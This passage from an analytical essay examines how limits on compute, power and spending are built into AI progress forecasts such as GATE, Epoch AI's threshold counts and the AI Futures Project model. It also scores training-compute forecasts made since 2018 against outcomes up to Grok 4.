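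An appendix adds human researchers to the model and gives them about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress. If a developer's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving growth in compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If a shortage of money also slows hiring, the slowdown is 50% again.

That answers the objection for human staff but not for AI labour, which could grow much faster. With the appendix's figures, halving compute growth from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year would not affect the time horizon if research labour grew about fivefold a year instead of 1.6-fold. Pass-through could therefore be nearly complete while people do most of the research and much weaker once AI does.

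### Limits inside a model of the whole economy

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute as given, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates it from a model in which AI automates work, the economy grows, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. A hypothetical planner divides each year's output between consumption and several kinds of investment to make people as well off as possible over time. If chips become expensive, the planner can spend more on algorithms, so the model includes a supply response that someone adjusting a forecast by hand might leave out.

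Limits enter GATE in several places. The first is the cost of expanding quickly. If yearly additions to the world's compute equal a fraction x of the existing stock, each unit costs more than it would under very slow expansion, by a factor of:

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·x)

The default settings are a = 2 years and χ = 4. With these settings, adding a quarter of the existing stock in a year doubles the unit cost, and adding as much as the whole stock raises it tenfold. Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgment, setting it above the 2 it had used for ordinary capital because it reasoned that chip factories are much harder to expand. These cost increases look too steep, since neither chips nor data centres became close to ten times as expensive in 2025, when the world's stock tripled.

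GATE also has ceilings on efficiency. Computing per dollar can rise to at most 100,000 times today's level, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the distance left to that maximum on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold improvement would cover two of the five orders of magnitude, so growth would be at 60% of its unconstrained rate. Algorithms have a similar ceiling, which Epoch AI calls "highly speculative". A rough argument from image recognition put the possible improvement at about ten orders of magnitude, another from the human brain put it at twelve, and past trends suggested at least four. Users can set this ceiling anywhere from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

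The last limit is heat. Computing at a large enough scale would warm the planet, so usable compute levels off near 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Epoch AI put the compute available for running AI systems at the start of 2025 at about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which is ten orders of magnitude lower, so this ceiling has no practical effect on a forecast for 2030.

GATE largely omits the limits that worry most AI forecasters. It does not separately model training data, electricity supply or chip-making capacity, though the cost of rapid expansion stands in for some of them. Epoch AI says that leaving out data could make the model's automation dates too early, and that it would like to add power and chip capacity. The model's planner also invests whatever amount is best for society, whereas real investors may become too nervous to invest that much.

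Even so, an explicit model's inputs are easy to change. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, an earlier one of the same type, gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), putting the newer data into his model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE with its median settings gives 2034.

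### A power limit applied by hand

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable AI models developers will train with more than a given amount of compute, which matters for laws that apply above a threshold. The forecast has six inputs: spending on the largest training run, compute per dollar, length of runs, number of notable models per year, number of models near the largest, and how compute is spread across models. The median scenario gives 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, compared with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one.

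Power is not among the six inputs. After drafting the scenarios, Epoch AI added up the electricity that all the predicted training runs would need in 2030 and judged the total too high in two of them. It then lowered projected spending on the largest run from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Training would then need about 50 GW in the median scenario, or half the AI power capacity Epoch AI expected worldwide. The aggressive scenario would still need 700 GW, which Epoch AI considered plausible but unlikely.

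These cuts of 0.18 and 0.30 orders of magnitude are judgmental adjustments, even though they are made inside a model, and they are hard to see in the results. Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a simple extrapolation of historical trends, with spending growing about threefold a year. But spending would need to grow only about 2.3-fold a year to get from the $3 billion it gives for the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI discloses the cut and explains it in an appendix, so a reader can undo it.

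Judgment also entered through staff forecasts. Thirteen Epoch AI staff members forecast spending and the number of models near the frontier, and the chosen paths roughly matched their averages. Epoch AI presents the match as reassurance, but the forecasts had helped shape the scenarios, so they are not an independent check.

Epoch AI tested its method against past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above four compute thresholds in 2024 and was off by an average of five models. Using data up to 2019, it was off by an average of 8.5. These tests extended the training compute trend directly instead of rebuilding it from spending and the other inputs. The results support extrapolation over two to five years, but they don't show whether the power adjustment works.

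### Slower compute in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its later model estimates when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. The model starts with METR's time-horizon trend, then slows it to account for slower growth in compute and staff and speeds it up to account for AI's help with research. By default, the time horizon also grows faster than exponentially, because the group argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length.

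The group argues that a model lets other people see which trends and assumptions its forecasts rest on. The group adds that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. The new model assumes slower growth in both compute and staff. With median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of this roughly five-year delay to the slower growth, another to counting experiment compute as an input to research, one to revised parameters, and two to a smaller boost from AI before it reaches the milestone.

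Part of that smaller boost came from correcting mistakes. The earlier model had a programming error, and its builders had also assumed, without realising it, that software improvements never get harder to find. This is good evidence for explicit models, since nobody can search a forecaster's intuition for such errors, though the mistakes had already affected a widely read forecast.

Limits affect the forecast much less than other modeling choices do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found that assuming plain exponential growth in the time horizon delayed the Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. Limits on compute matter more if AI progress turns out to be slow. One of the project's forecasters explained that growth in compute and staff slows in the model's later years, which spreads the later possible dates over more years.

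The forecasts then moved the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time after new measurements from METR. Kokotajlo also used his judgment to adjust a parameter instead of the final date, cutting the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

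By the group's second-quarter update, the model had three ways of locating the milestone: time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster chose how to weight them. An explicit limit can go out of date like any other forecast. The AI Futures Project had not updated its projections of compute and staff since December 2025, although one forecaster, Brendan Halstead, now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had then.

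Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift also suggest how AI labour might weaken pass-through. He thought AI was making engineers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. After a year, engineers would be about 6.3 times as fast as normal, or 3.1 times their starting speed. If staff also grew 1.6-fold, coding labour would grow about fivefold that year. That is roughly the growth needed to offset a halving of compute growth, according to the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues. Coding is only part of research, so the offset would be smaller.

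After running the model, the forecasters adjust its results by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and for shortages of training data, which the model does not treat separately. Halstead later lowered the chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. According to a reply published by the AI Futures Project, one forecaster thought the biggest difference between his view and Kokotajlo's, apart from the parameters, was "a pure vibes-level difference".

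Lifland defends adjusting a model's forecast by hand with an earlier example. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 instead. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate, but he based this on a newer model rather than an outcome, so the example can't yet count as a success. The group publishes the model's date alongside each forecaster's own, so anyone can score the hand adjustments once AI reaches the milestone.

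## How forecasts of training compute have fared since 2018

Forecasts of training compute are the easiest to score, because the first well-known trend line dates from 2018 and the target dates of several forecasts have since passed. Most people who predicted slower growth than that trend thought a single training run would soon cost more than anyone could pay. They were right that the trend could not continue, but growth fell below it long before money ran out. Even then, training compute grew faster than several cautious forecasts implied.

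### The largest known training runs

The table lists the record training runs used to score the forecasts. The figures up to GPT-3 come from the forecasters discussed below. The early 2022 figure is the endpoint of a trend line that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted to record-setting models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Epoch AI estimated the later figures, using hardware and training time where developers disclose them.

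| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 320,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| Fitted record level | Early 2022 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9 |
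| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |

The record for training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, by fitting a line to the five largest models at each date.

The record for training compute rises in jumps. It did not change for 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then rose ninefold in a day, so a forecast for early 2025 can look too high or too low depending on which week's record it is compared with. Errors smaller than about half an order of magnitude are therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

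### OpenAI's trend of 2018

In May 2018 the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis that later writers usually call *AI and Compute*. They estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, counting the operations directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the deep-learning boom, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

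Training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. But they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. The largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they thought absolute limits were far away.

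An exponential trend would have reached the limits on spending fairly soon. If spending on hardware for one training run had grown tenfold a year from $5 million, it would have passed $1 trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would have let the trend in compute continue somewhat longer.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a firmer forecast at a US House of Representatives hearing in 2018. He expected the trend to continue for the next five years on proven hardware alone, which was pure extrapolation. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that the trend line stood at just over one million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the line was at about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The record for a training run was then near 10²⁴ FLOP, so the line was 1.9 orders of magnitude too high.

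By mid-2023, when Brockman's five years ended, the trend line had reached 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training GPT-4 had taken 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the line was too high by 2.2 orders of magnitude. Extended to July 2025, the line gives 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 900 times Grok 4's training compute, or 3.0 orders of magnitude too high.

### Carey's spending ceiling

Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when such runs would become unaffordable. The calculation needs the cost of the largest current run, the most that anyone would pay and the speed at which costs were rising:

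Years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ (growth in compute − fall in price)

Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute, which is growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run (0.25 orders of magnitude a year), but recently only tenfold every 12 years (0.08 orders of magnitude a year). Subtracting these rates from the growth in compute shows that the cost of the largest run was growing by 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year.

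Carey used $10 million as the current cost, based on AlphaGo Zero and including its earlier test runs. DeepMind's chief executive had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects also used it. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

Carey set one spending ceiling at $20 billion, close to the yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google. He set another at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the share that the government had spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. He also considered specialised chips that might make computing 1,000 times cheaper than the usual trend would.

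Carey makes a small error in his footnotes by using 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold increases per year. The table gives his results and the corrected ones.

| Ceiling | Carey's result | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, one technology company | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| $200 billion, the US government | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
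| $200 billion with 1,000-fold cheaper chips | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

The correction hardly changes Carey's conclusion that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years. A company acting alone could not keep up with the trend beyond about 2022, so Carey called Brockman's forecast bold.

Carey presented these figures as upper bounds and said that the trend might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. His claim was correct, since the trend did end within the limit, but it was weak because it would also have been correct if growth had stopped the next day. Under his assumptions, the largest training run a company could afford in early 2022 would have used 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 1,000 times the actual record. Even now, nobody is known to have trained a model that large.

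Garfinkel (2019), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, used the same data to argue that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected AI progress to slow fairly soon, unless something major changed. Unlike Carey's forecast, this one covered capability as well as compute, and it does not follow from a spending ceiling alone.

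### A trend that broke far below the ceiling

The 3.4-month doubling trend in training compute ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used to train large models doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the trend, a training run in early 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute.

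Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5–12 million and that a training run large enough to stay on trend would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion. Carey's ceiling on what a private company could spend was 13 to 100 times the cost of that on-trend run. On his assumptions, a large technology company could have paid for the run, but none did, so the limit he named did not end the trend. GPT-3 probably cost less than AlphaGo Zero.

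Readers of Lyzhov's post suggested other causes, including temporary disruption in the chip market. Another was that companies had little reason to spend 100 times more when nobody had yet earned back the first $5–12 million. That would also be a limit on capital, but it depends on expected returns rather than the size of a company's budget, and it can change quickly when a product starts to sell.

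Sevilla and colleagues offered an explanation based on how OpenAI measured the trend. Using 123 systems instead of 15, they found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than other developers used. OpenAI fitted its trend from ordinary models in 2012 to these flagship projects in 2017, so it counted a one-off jump in budgets as continuing growth.

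When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's estimate. Excluding the large-scale models lengthened it to 4.5 months. They acknowledged that a single trend that slowed after 2017 could also explain the data, and that they had first picked out the large-scale models by eye. They preferred to explain the data by a one-off jump because companies' funding had changed sharply and a jump better accounted for what happened after 2017.

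Moore corrected this type of error in 1975, when he removed a one-off gain from his trend for chips. A forecaster in 2018 could have done the same by asking how much of the growth in training compute came from companies deciding to spend more. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million, at public prices, for training AlphaGo Zero, which was a showpiece. A similar estimate for GPT-3 is about $4.6 million.

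The pause was no better a basis for forecasting. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's finding as a doubling time of more than two years. Lyzhov did not extend this rate, but extending it from GPT-3 would have given a forecast of less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for July 2025, at least 2.4 orders of magnitude too low.

### Lohn and Musser's two claims

Lohn and Musser, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the cost argument in January 2022 and added dates. They priced computing on Google's specialised AI chips at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. At that price, a training run on the 3.4-month doubling trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. It would have cost as much as the US National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022, the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

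Falling prices made little difference to Lohn and Musser's forecast. The cost of continuing the trend would reach US GDP five months later if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every four years, and 11 months later if it doubled every two. They concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not done so already.

The first half of that conclusion was unlikely to be wrong, because the trend had already broken. The largest training run by the end of 2021 used about one-ninetieth of the compute that the trend implied. Their report showed that GPT-3 had already fallen below the trend, using 3,640 petaFLOPS-days when the trend line stood at 20,000. Even so, they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

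Their second claim was that compute would keep growing, but more slowly. They inferred that progress would have to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute, and advised policymakers to prioritise attracting and training researchers over outspending rivals on computing.

The cost calculation does not support this inference, because it rules out a doubling every 3.4 months but not one every five or six months, which would still transform the field within a few years. From early 2022 to July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 500-fold. Algorithms also improved quickly, so the advice about researchers may have been sound, but developers kept increasing compute.

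The price of computing also fell faster than in any of Lohn and Musser's cases. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, based on 246 million H100-hours at about $2 each. That is close to Lohn and Musser's price for a 2021 training run on the trend line, but it bought nearly six times as much compute. A dollar therefore bought about 5.3 times as much compute after three and a half years, while a doubling every two years would have given 3.4 times. The comparison is rough because one figure uses a list price and the other a market rate, for different companies' chips, and because developers also moved to less precise arithmetic.

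### A trend with an expiry date

In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla of Epoch AI published the first adjusted forecast to give a figure for each date. They assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months until a "reversion date" and then return to the older pace of Moore's law, doubling about every 20 months.

To choose that date, they repeated Carey's calculation with the slower trend. Halving the growth rate of compute roughly doubles the time until costs reach the ceiling, so the limits moved from 2022–2028 to 2030–2040. How long the fast trend could last depended on how quickly computing became cheaper, and they gave a weight of 75% to about 8 more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years.

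The change is gradual. For a year t and a reversion date R, the weight on the fast trend is:

w = exp[−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²)]

The growth rate is then a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

g = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1−w)

The weight on the initial growth rate starts at 1 in 2022 and falls to about 0.6 at the reversion date. If that date is 2030, the weight in 2025 is 0.93, which lowers growth from 0.60 to 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. Across 10,000 simulations with varying growth rates and reversion dates, the median for 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from about 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called this a projection of past trends, not their best prediction.

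Scoring the projection requires knowing which day of the year its annual values refer to. It gives 10^32.42 FLOP for 2040 and 10^35.26 FLOP for 2050, and passes 10^34.36 FLOP in August 2046. On a log scale, a straight line from the 2040 value to the 2050 value reaches 10^34.36 FLOP after 6.8 years. That fits August 2046 only if the values refer to 1 January and growth is slightly faster early in the decade. If they referred to the middle of each year, the crossing would fall in 2047.

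On 1 January 2025 the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The projection was 0.2 orders of magnitude too high, but the outcome was well inside the range. When xAI released Grok-3 seven weeks later, the projection became too low. Its interpolated value for July 2025 is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 0.5 orders of magnitude below Grok 4 and puts Grok 4 outside the range.

Under the formula, a reversion date of 2030 lowers a three-year forecast by 0.14 orders of magnitude, and a date of 2034 lowers it by 0.07. Most of the weight was on the earlier dates, so the same trend without reversion would have given about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025 and 2.2 × 10²⁶ in July.

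| Date | Outcome | Error with reversion | Error without reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.5 | −0.4 |

McNees's ratio J is about 0.4 in January, which means the adjustment was too small, and about −0.4 in July, which means it went in the wrong direction. Both July errors depend on xAI's models. Without them, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the adjusted projection would have been almost exactly right. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

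This adjustment was designed to be tiny in the first three years and grow later. It reaches about 0.4 orders of magnitude by 2030, so comparing the forecast with actual training compute then will be a better test. The projections in Epoch AI's 2024 study of power, chips and data also can't be checked until 2030.

### Forecasts of what developers would spend

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a spending limit into a model. The model estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with economic effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it neared 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, it would grow with that economy.

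The most expensive known training run of 2025 was Grok 4, at $490 million. Compared with that figure, Cotra's forecast was 0.3 orders of magnitude too high, or 0.4 after adjusting for inflation since 2020. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra expected developers to keep the most expensive run unreleased, and thought it might cost two to eight times as much as released ones. If a company carried out such a run in 2025, the forecast could have been right or too low.

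Cotra's 2020 forecast of training compute for 2025 was close because two errors nearly cancelled. Cotra expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a training run and assumed that each dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developer spent half as much as Cotra had expected, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computing. In 2022 Cotra became more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, which moved the spending forecast in the right direction.

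*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also finds that Cotra's forecasts of yearly growth in spending and in computing per dollar were close. It notes that the model left out longer training runs, another source of growth in compute.

Forecasters who had more recent data did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Of these, 31 or 32 forecast how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Their median was $35 million, with a range of $10–70 million around it. Hadshar reports that the median was already too low by 2023.

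Training Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have cost about $50 million at the price per operation that xAI paid for Grok 4. Computing was more expensive when Google trained Gemini, so this figure is a rough minimum for the outcome. The superforecasters' forecast was therefore at least 0.1 orders of magnitude too low at their deadline. Just over six months later, xAI released Grok 4, which had cost 14 times what they forecast.

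According to Hadshar, many superforecasters estimated current costs and added a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies would pay for a transformative system. The superforecasters' forecasts to 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years. They did not name a shortage that would slow growth so much, so their forecast resembles the flattened trends in the psychology experiments more than an adjustment for a measured limit. Forecasts by existential risk experts in the same tournament were closer to Cotra's by about an order of magnitude.

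### Later forecasts of a slowdown

In *Scaling AI*, CSET cited diminishing returns as a reason for growth in training compute to slow. Raising a model's budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of programming problems it solved from about 65% to 75%. On that curve, $1 billion would raise the share to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. CSET saw early signs that diminishing returns were already making developers less interested in larger models, and wrote that growth in compute for the largest models "appears to be slowing".

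CSET gave no rate or date in that statement, so its error can't be measured in orders of magnitude. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 without a lasting slowdown, although the long gap before Grok-3 might have looked like one. CSET pointed out that small gains in performance may justify much higher costs if they enable a valuable new ability. How much a developer will pay depends on what the extra 5 percentage points are worth, which the curve does not show.

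*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, allowed for limits on both cost and hardware. Compute for the largest models was doubling every seven months and their cost every ten. Scharre assumed that the doubling time for cost would lengthen by 1.5 months each year as spending approached the most that private companies could afford, and described this rate as arbitrary. The projection reached 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

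Scharre's forecast of a training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute cannot be judged yet. Grok 4 used about 24 times GPT-4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year from there, a developer would reach 1,000 times in late 2027, near the early end of the period Scharre gave.

Grok 4 allows a rough interim test of two forecasts. A seven-month doubling time implies 16-fold growth in training compute between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4, to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying Scharre's slowdown in spending from GPT-4's release reduces the growth to about 12-fold, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These forecasts are too low by 0.2 and 0.3 orders of magnitude, respectively. Counting from August 2022 instead, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, makes the forecast with the slowdown slightly more accurate than the one without it, so the two are too close for 2025 data to show which is better.

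### What developers have disclosed since Grok 4

In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known by compute. The gap between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3 was just as long, but there is now much less evidence about the size of training runs because leading developers publish so little about them.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no compute estimates for them. For many earlier models, Epoch AI inferred training compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by an average factor of 2.2 when tried on models with known compute. The method does not work for reasoning models, which also gain ability from the compute they use while answering. For Grok 4, Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

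Developers have had the hardware for larger runs. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a monthly capacity equivalent to more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a three-month run could have used over twice Grok 4's compute. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has since reached the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A 90-day run there at 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceX stated in a May 2026 stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training at the site. The company was also renting part of its capacity to Anthropic.

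Developers may also have chosen not to attempt larger runs for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies had found other ways to improve their models, especially training them to reason, and were spending heavily on experiments. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expected very large initial training runs to return once the gains from reasoning became harder to get. If this account is right, developers paused because they had a better use for the same chips, and a forecaster who looked only at shortages would have missed the pause.

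Extrapolating fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 gives a record of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4, that extrapolation is an order of magnitude too high, and Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla's adjusted projection of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.3 orders of magnitude too high. If a company has used most of Colossus 2 for a single run, the extrapolation could be about right and the adjusted projection 0.7 orders of magnitude too low.

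It may remain hard to tell how accurate forecasts of training compute have been. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and its rules cover the case where Epoch AI stops publishing estimates. In one extrapolation, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. That date is next month, and many of the candidate models lack a compute estimate.

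### The scores and the choice of baseline

The table gives each forecast in date order. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Method | Predicted value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend (May 2018) | Pure extrapolation, extended to July 2025 | 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | +3.0 |
| Brockman (2018) | Same trend for five years | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | +2.2 |
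| Carey (July 2018) | Spending ceiling | Trend ends within 3.5–10 years | Ended around 2018 | Correct, no value given |
| Cotra (2020) | Spending path in a model | $1 billion run in 2025 | $490 million | +0.3 |
| Lohn and Musser (January 2022) | Spending ceiling | Trend breaks by about 2025 | Already broken | Correct, no value given |
| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla (2022) | Six-month doubling with reversion | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | +0.2 |
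| Superforecasters (2022) | Current cost, modestly raised | $35 million by end of 2024 | At least $50 million | −0.1 or lower |
| CSET, *Scaling AI* | Diminishing returns | Growth slowing | Fivefold a year since 2020 | No value given |
| Scharre (2024) | Slowing growth in cost | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 (reconstructed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.3 |

The adjusted forecasts were much more accurate than OpenAI's trend line. Each one that gave a figure came within about half an order of magnitude of the outcome for the date it was predicting, while the trend line was off by two or three orders of magnitude. Carey was also right to reject the line, as were Lohn and Musser. But the line was based on 15 systems over less than six years, and it had stopped fitting the data by the time most of the adjusted forecasts appeared. By 2022, forecasters could choose among several slower trends.

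The next table extends six trends to July 2025, none of which allows for a future limit, and compares them with Grok 4. The two rates based on data from before mid-2020 come from Epoch AI's test of how well a forecaster could have anticipated GPT-4, and the table extends them from GPT-3. The 8.5- and 9.9-month trends start from the levels that Sevilla and colleagues fitted for early 2022. The six-month trend is the projection by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla without reversion.

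| Models and period | Doubling time | Value for July 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 4.5 × 10²⁹ | +3.0 |
| Frontier models, to mid-2020 | 4.3 months | 6 × 10²⁷ | +1.1 |
| All milestone models, 2010–2022 | 6 months | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | −0.4 |
| Notable models, to mid-2020 | 7.2 months | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | −0.6 |
| Record-setting models, 2016–2022 | 8.5 months | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | −1.2 |
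| Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | −1.5 |

Four of the six extrapolations were too low, so any downward adjustment to those four would have increased their error in July 2025. The choice of data changed the forecast by up to 4.5 orders of magnitude, while the choice of reversion date changed it by less than 0.2.

The trend in past record-setting runs was the most natural basis for forecasting the largest training run, but it was too low by a factor of 18. Sevilla and colleagues had warned against fitting a line to records because a few outliers dominate it. One outlier, AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute so early that it made growth before 2018 look too steep in OpenAI's analysis and flattened the trend in any analysis that started from it.

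The extrapolation from the longest series was the most accurate of these. Its six-month doubling time came from about 100 models over 12 years, a period that included the jump in budgets after 2015 and the pause that followed, and it missed by 0.4 orders of magnitude after more than three years. Epoch AI's fivefold rate would fit even better, but it relies on data up to 2026, so it isn't a forecast of 2025. The only adjustment for limits that can be tested directly was slightly more accurate than the six-month trend in January 2025 and slightly less accurate in July.

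## Forecast shortages of power and chips against what was built

Forecasts of power and chip shortages are easier to check than forecasts of training compute, because AI companies can keep the size of a training run secret. Satellite images show the cooling equipment of a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city, and chipmakers' accounts give a rough count of the chips they sell. But few shortage forecasts give a quantity, so the usual test is whether growth slowed by the date the forecaster named.

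### Warnings that electricity would run short

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave some of the earliest dates for a power shortage. China Daily (2023) reported in August of that year that he expected the US to go from a shortage of silicon to a shortage of electricity within two years. In early 2024 he told a conference that electrical transformers would run short first. He predicted that electricity would follow in 2025, when companies "just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips", according to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*.

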